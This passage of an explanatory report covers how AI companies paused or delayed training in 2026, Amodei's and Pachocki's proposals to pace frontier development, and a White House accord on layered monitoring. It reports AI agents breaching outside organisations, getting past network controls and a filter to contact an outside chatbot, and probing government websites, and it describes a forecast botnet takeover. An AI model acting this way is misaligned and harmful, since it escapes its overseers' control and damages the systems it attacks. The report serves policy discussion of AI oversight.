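| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The July attack on Hugging Face |
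| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Its own models' breaches of three organisations |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that had got past network controls |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January | No incident, according to the company |

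News agencies disagreed about the cause of OpenAI's late September pause, but in both accounts OpenAI was responding to something its agents had done. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse on safety tests. OpenAI had observed the model's behaviour in tests but could only predict the harm that customers' copies would do.

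Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. The company wanted time to protect its model's weights from theft and to improve *alignment*, the match between a system's behaviour and what people want from it. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this work.

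Amodei forecast that AI may soon be able to build its own successors. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), he said that present systems cannot yet do this on their own. Because of this forecast, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop the next one. The wait slows development only slightly today but would matter more if development became faster. It would add about 8% to a 180-day development cycle, and it would double a cycle that AI had shortened to 14 days.

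Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back has led to "costly delays". Mathur adds that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. If the six-week delay carries through to the model's release and Chinese developers keep their pace, it would use up 12% to 23% of the American lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 8% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

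Anthropic can end this delay whenever it wishes by starting training. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that the company may wait beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. It cannot recover the lost weeks, but they are a small loss if the forecast proves wrong. No published rule required the delay, and the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders cannot tell what level of risk would lead it to wait again.

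### Proposals to slow the whole industry

Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for a slower pace. The first is that AI progress has become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

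Amodei therefore uses an observed harm mainly as evidence for a forecast. If the July attack were the whole problem, OpenAI could have repaired its test system and carried on. Slowing the whole industry makes sense only if similar failures are likely to recur and become more destructive. To show that they are likely to recur, Amodei cites the breaches at other companies, including his own. His claim that they will become more destructive rests on his estimate of how fast capabilities will grow. He gives a date and a scale of damage, which makes his warning more specific than most, but no probability.

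Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

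Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He writes that studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show both good and bad behaviour that researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

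Economists make the same point about option value, that waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown in 2026 than from one in 2023, at least for alignment research. But a pause can also give governments time to write laws and train inspectors, and they could have begun both in 2023. If they had, Amodei's proposals for inspection and coordination would be easier to carry out now.

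In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a managed pace at the frontier. Mathur reports that regulators could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or selling it. Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it.

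Zvi supports most of these measures but doubts that they are strong enough. A company could evade a duty to assess risks by writing an assessment that met the formal requirements but revealed little. He also thinks that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such AI safely, or would notice if it could not.

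OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more exact trigger on 22 November. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, known as a *token*. OpenAI reports its logarithm. If a model gives probability *p*~i~ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

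log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*~i~

A lower figure means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would score 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

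He forecasts that AI could set off a rush of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve their monitoring. A common limit on perplexity would guard against this only if perplexity reliably fell as models became more dangerous, which there are reasons to doubt. Zvi notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although later stages of training had made the models far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Companies also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so they cannot compare their scores directly.

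Pachocki accepts that the industry would need to combine several measures, but nobody has the equivalent of the records that let surgeons link an aneurysm's width to its chance of bursting. He has not proposed a number for the first limit, and any number would at first be largely a guess. A cautious guess could still be useful if companies agreed on it, because they would at least have to stop at the same point and examine what they had built.

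### The White House prefers self-policing

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some readers suspected Amodei of advertising his company before it sold shares. That suspicion is hard to test, because a sincere warning could use the same words as an advertisement.

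Trump's objection also relies on a forecast that the country with the best AI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Chatham House, a think tank in London, recommends that policymakers openly label such assumptions and ask what downsides a policy would have if AI progress flattened. Rivals could then catch up with the leader anyway, so a slowdown would sacrifice less than Trump fears, but it would also prevent less harm than Amodei hopes. Both men's arguments are strongest if rapid progress continues, but they disagree about whether the greater danger comes from the technology or from losing the race.

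On 29 September the administration offered an alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

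1. Technical staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and safeguards work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone corrects the problems.

The accord asks companies to watch for biological and chemical threats, which are mainly forecast harms, and to ensure that their models do not break into other systems, as models had repeatedly done that year. So an administration that refused to slow AI development was still willing to act on both forecasts and past incidents when the measure was light enough.

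The accord commits companies to having an outside evaluator, whereas California's SB 53 requires them only to describe how they use outside evaluators. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not name a common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose an evaluator and a test that suit it.

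The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that they discuss perplexity at these meetings. They could agree on a common limit there, but the accord has no penalty for a company that crosses one. A binding limit would need legislation, and competitors might need government support to lawfully agree to slow down.
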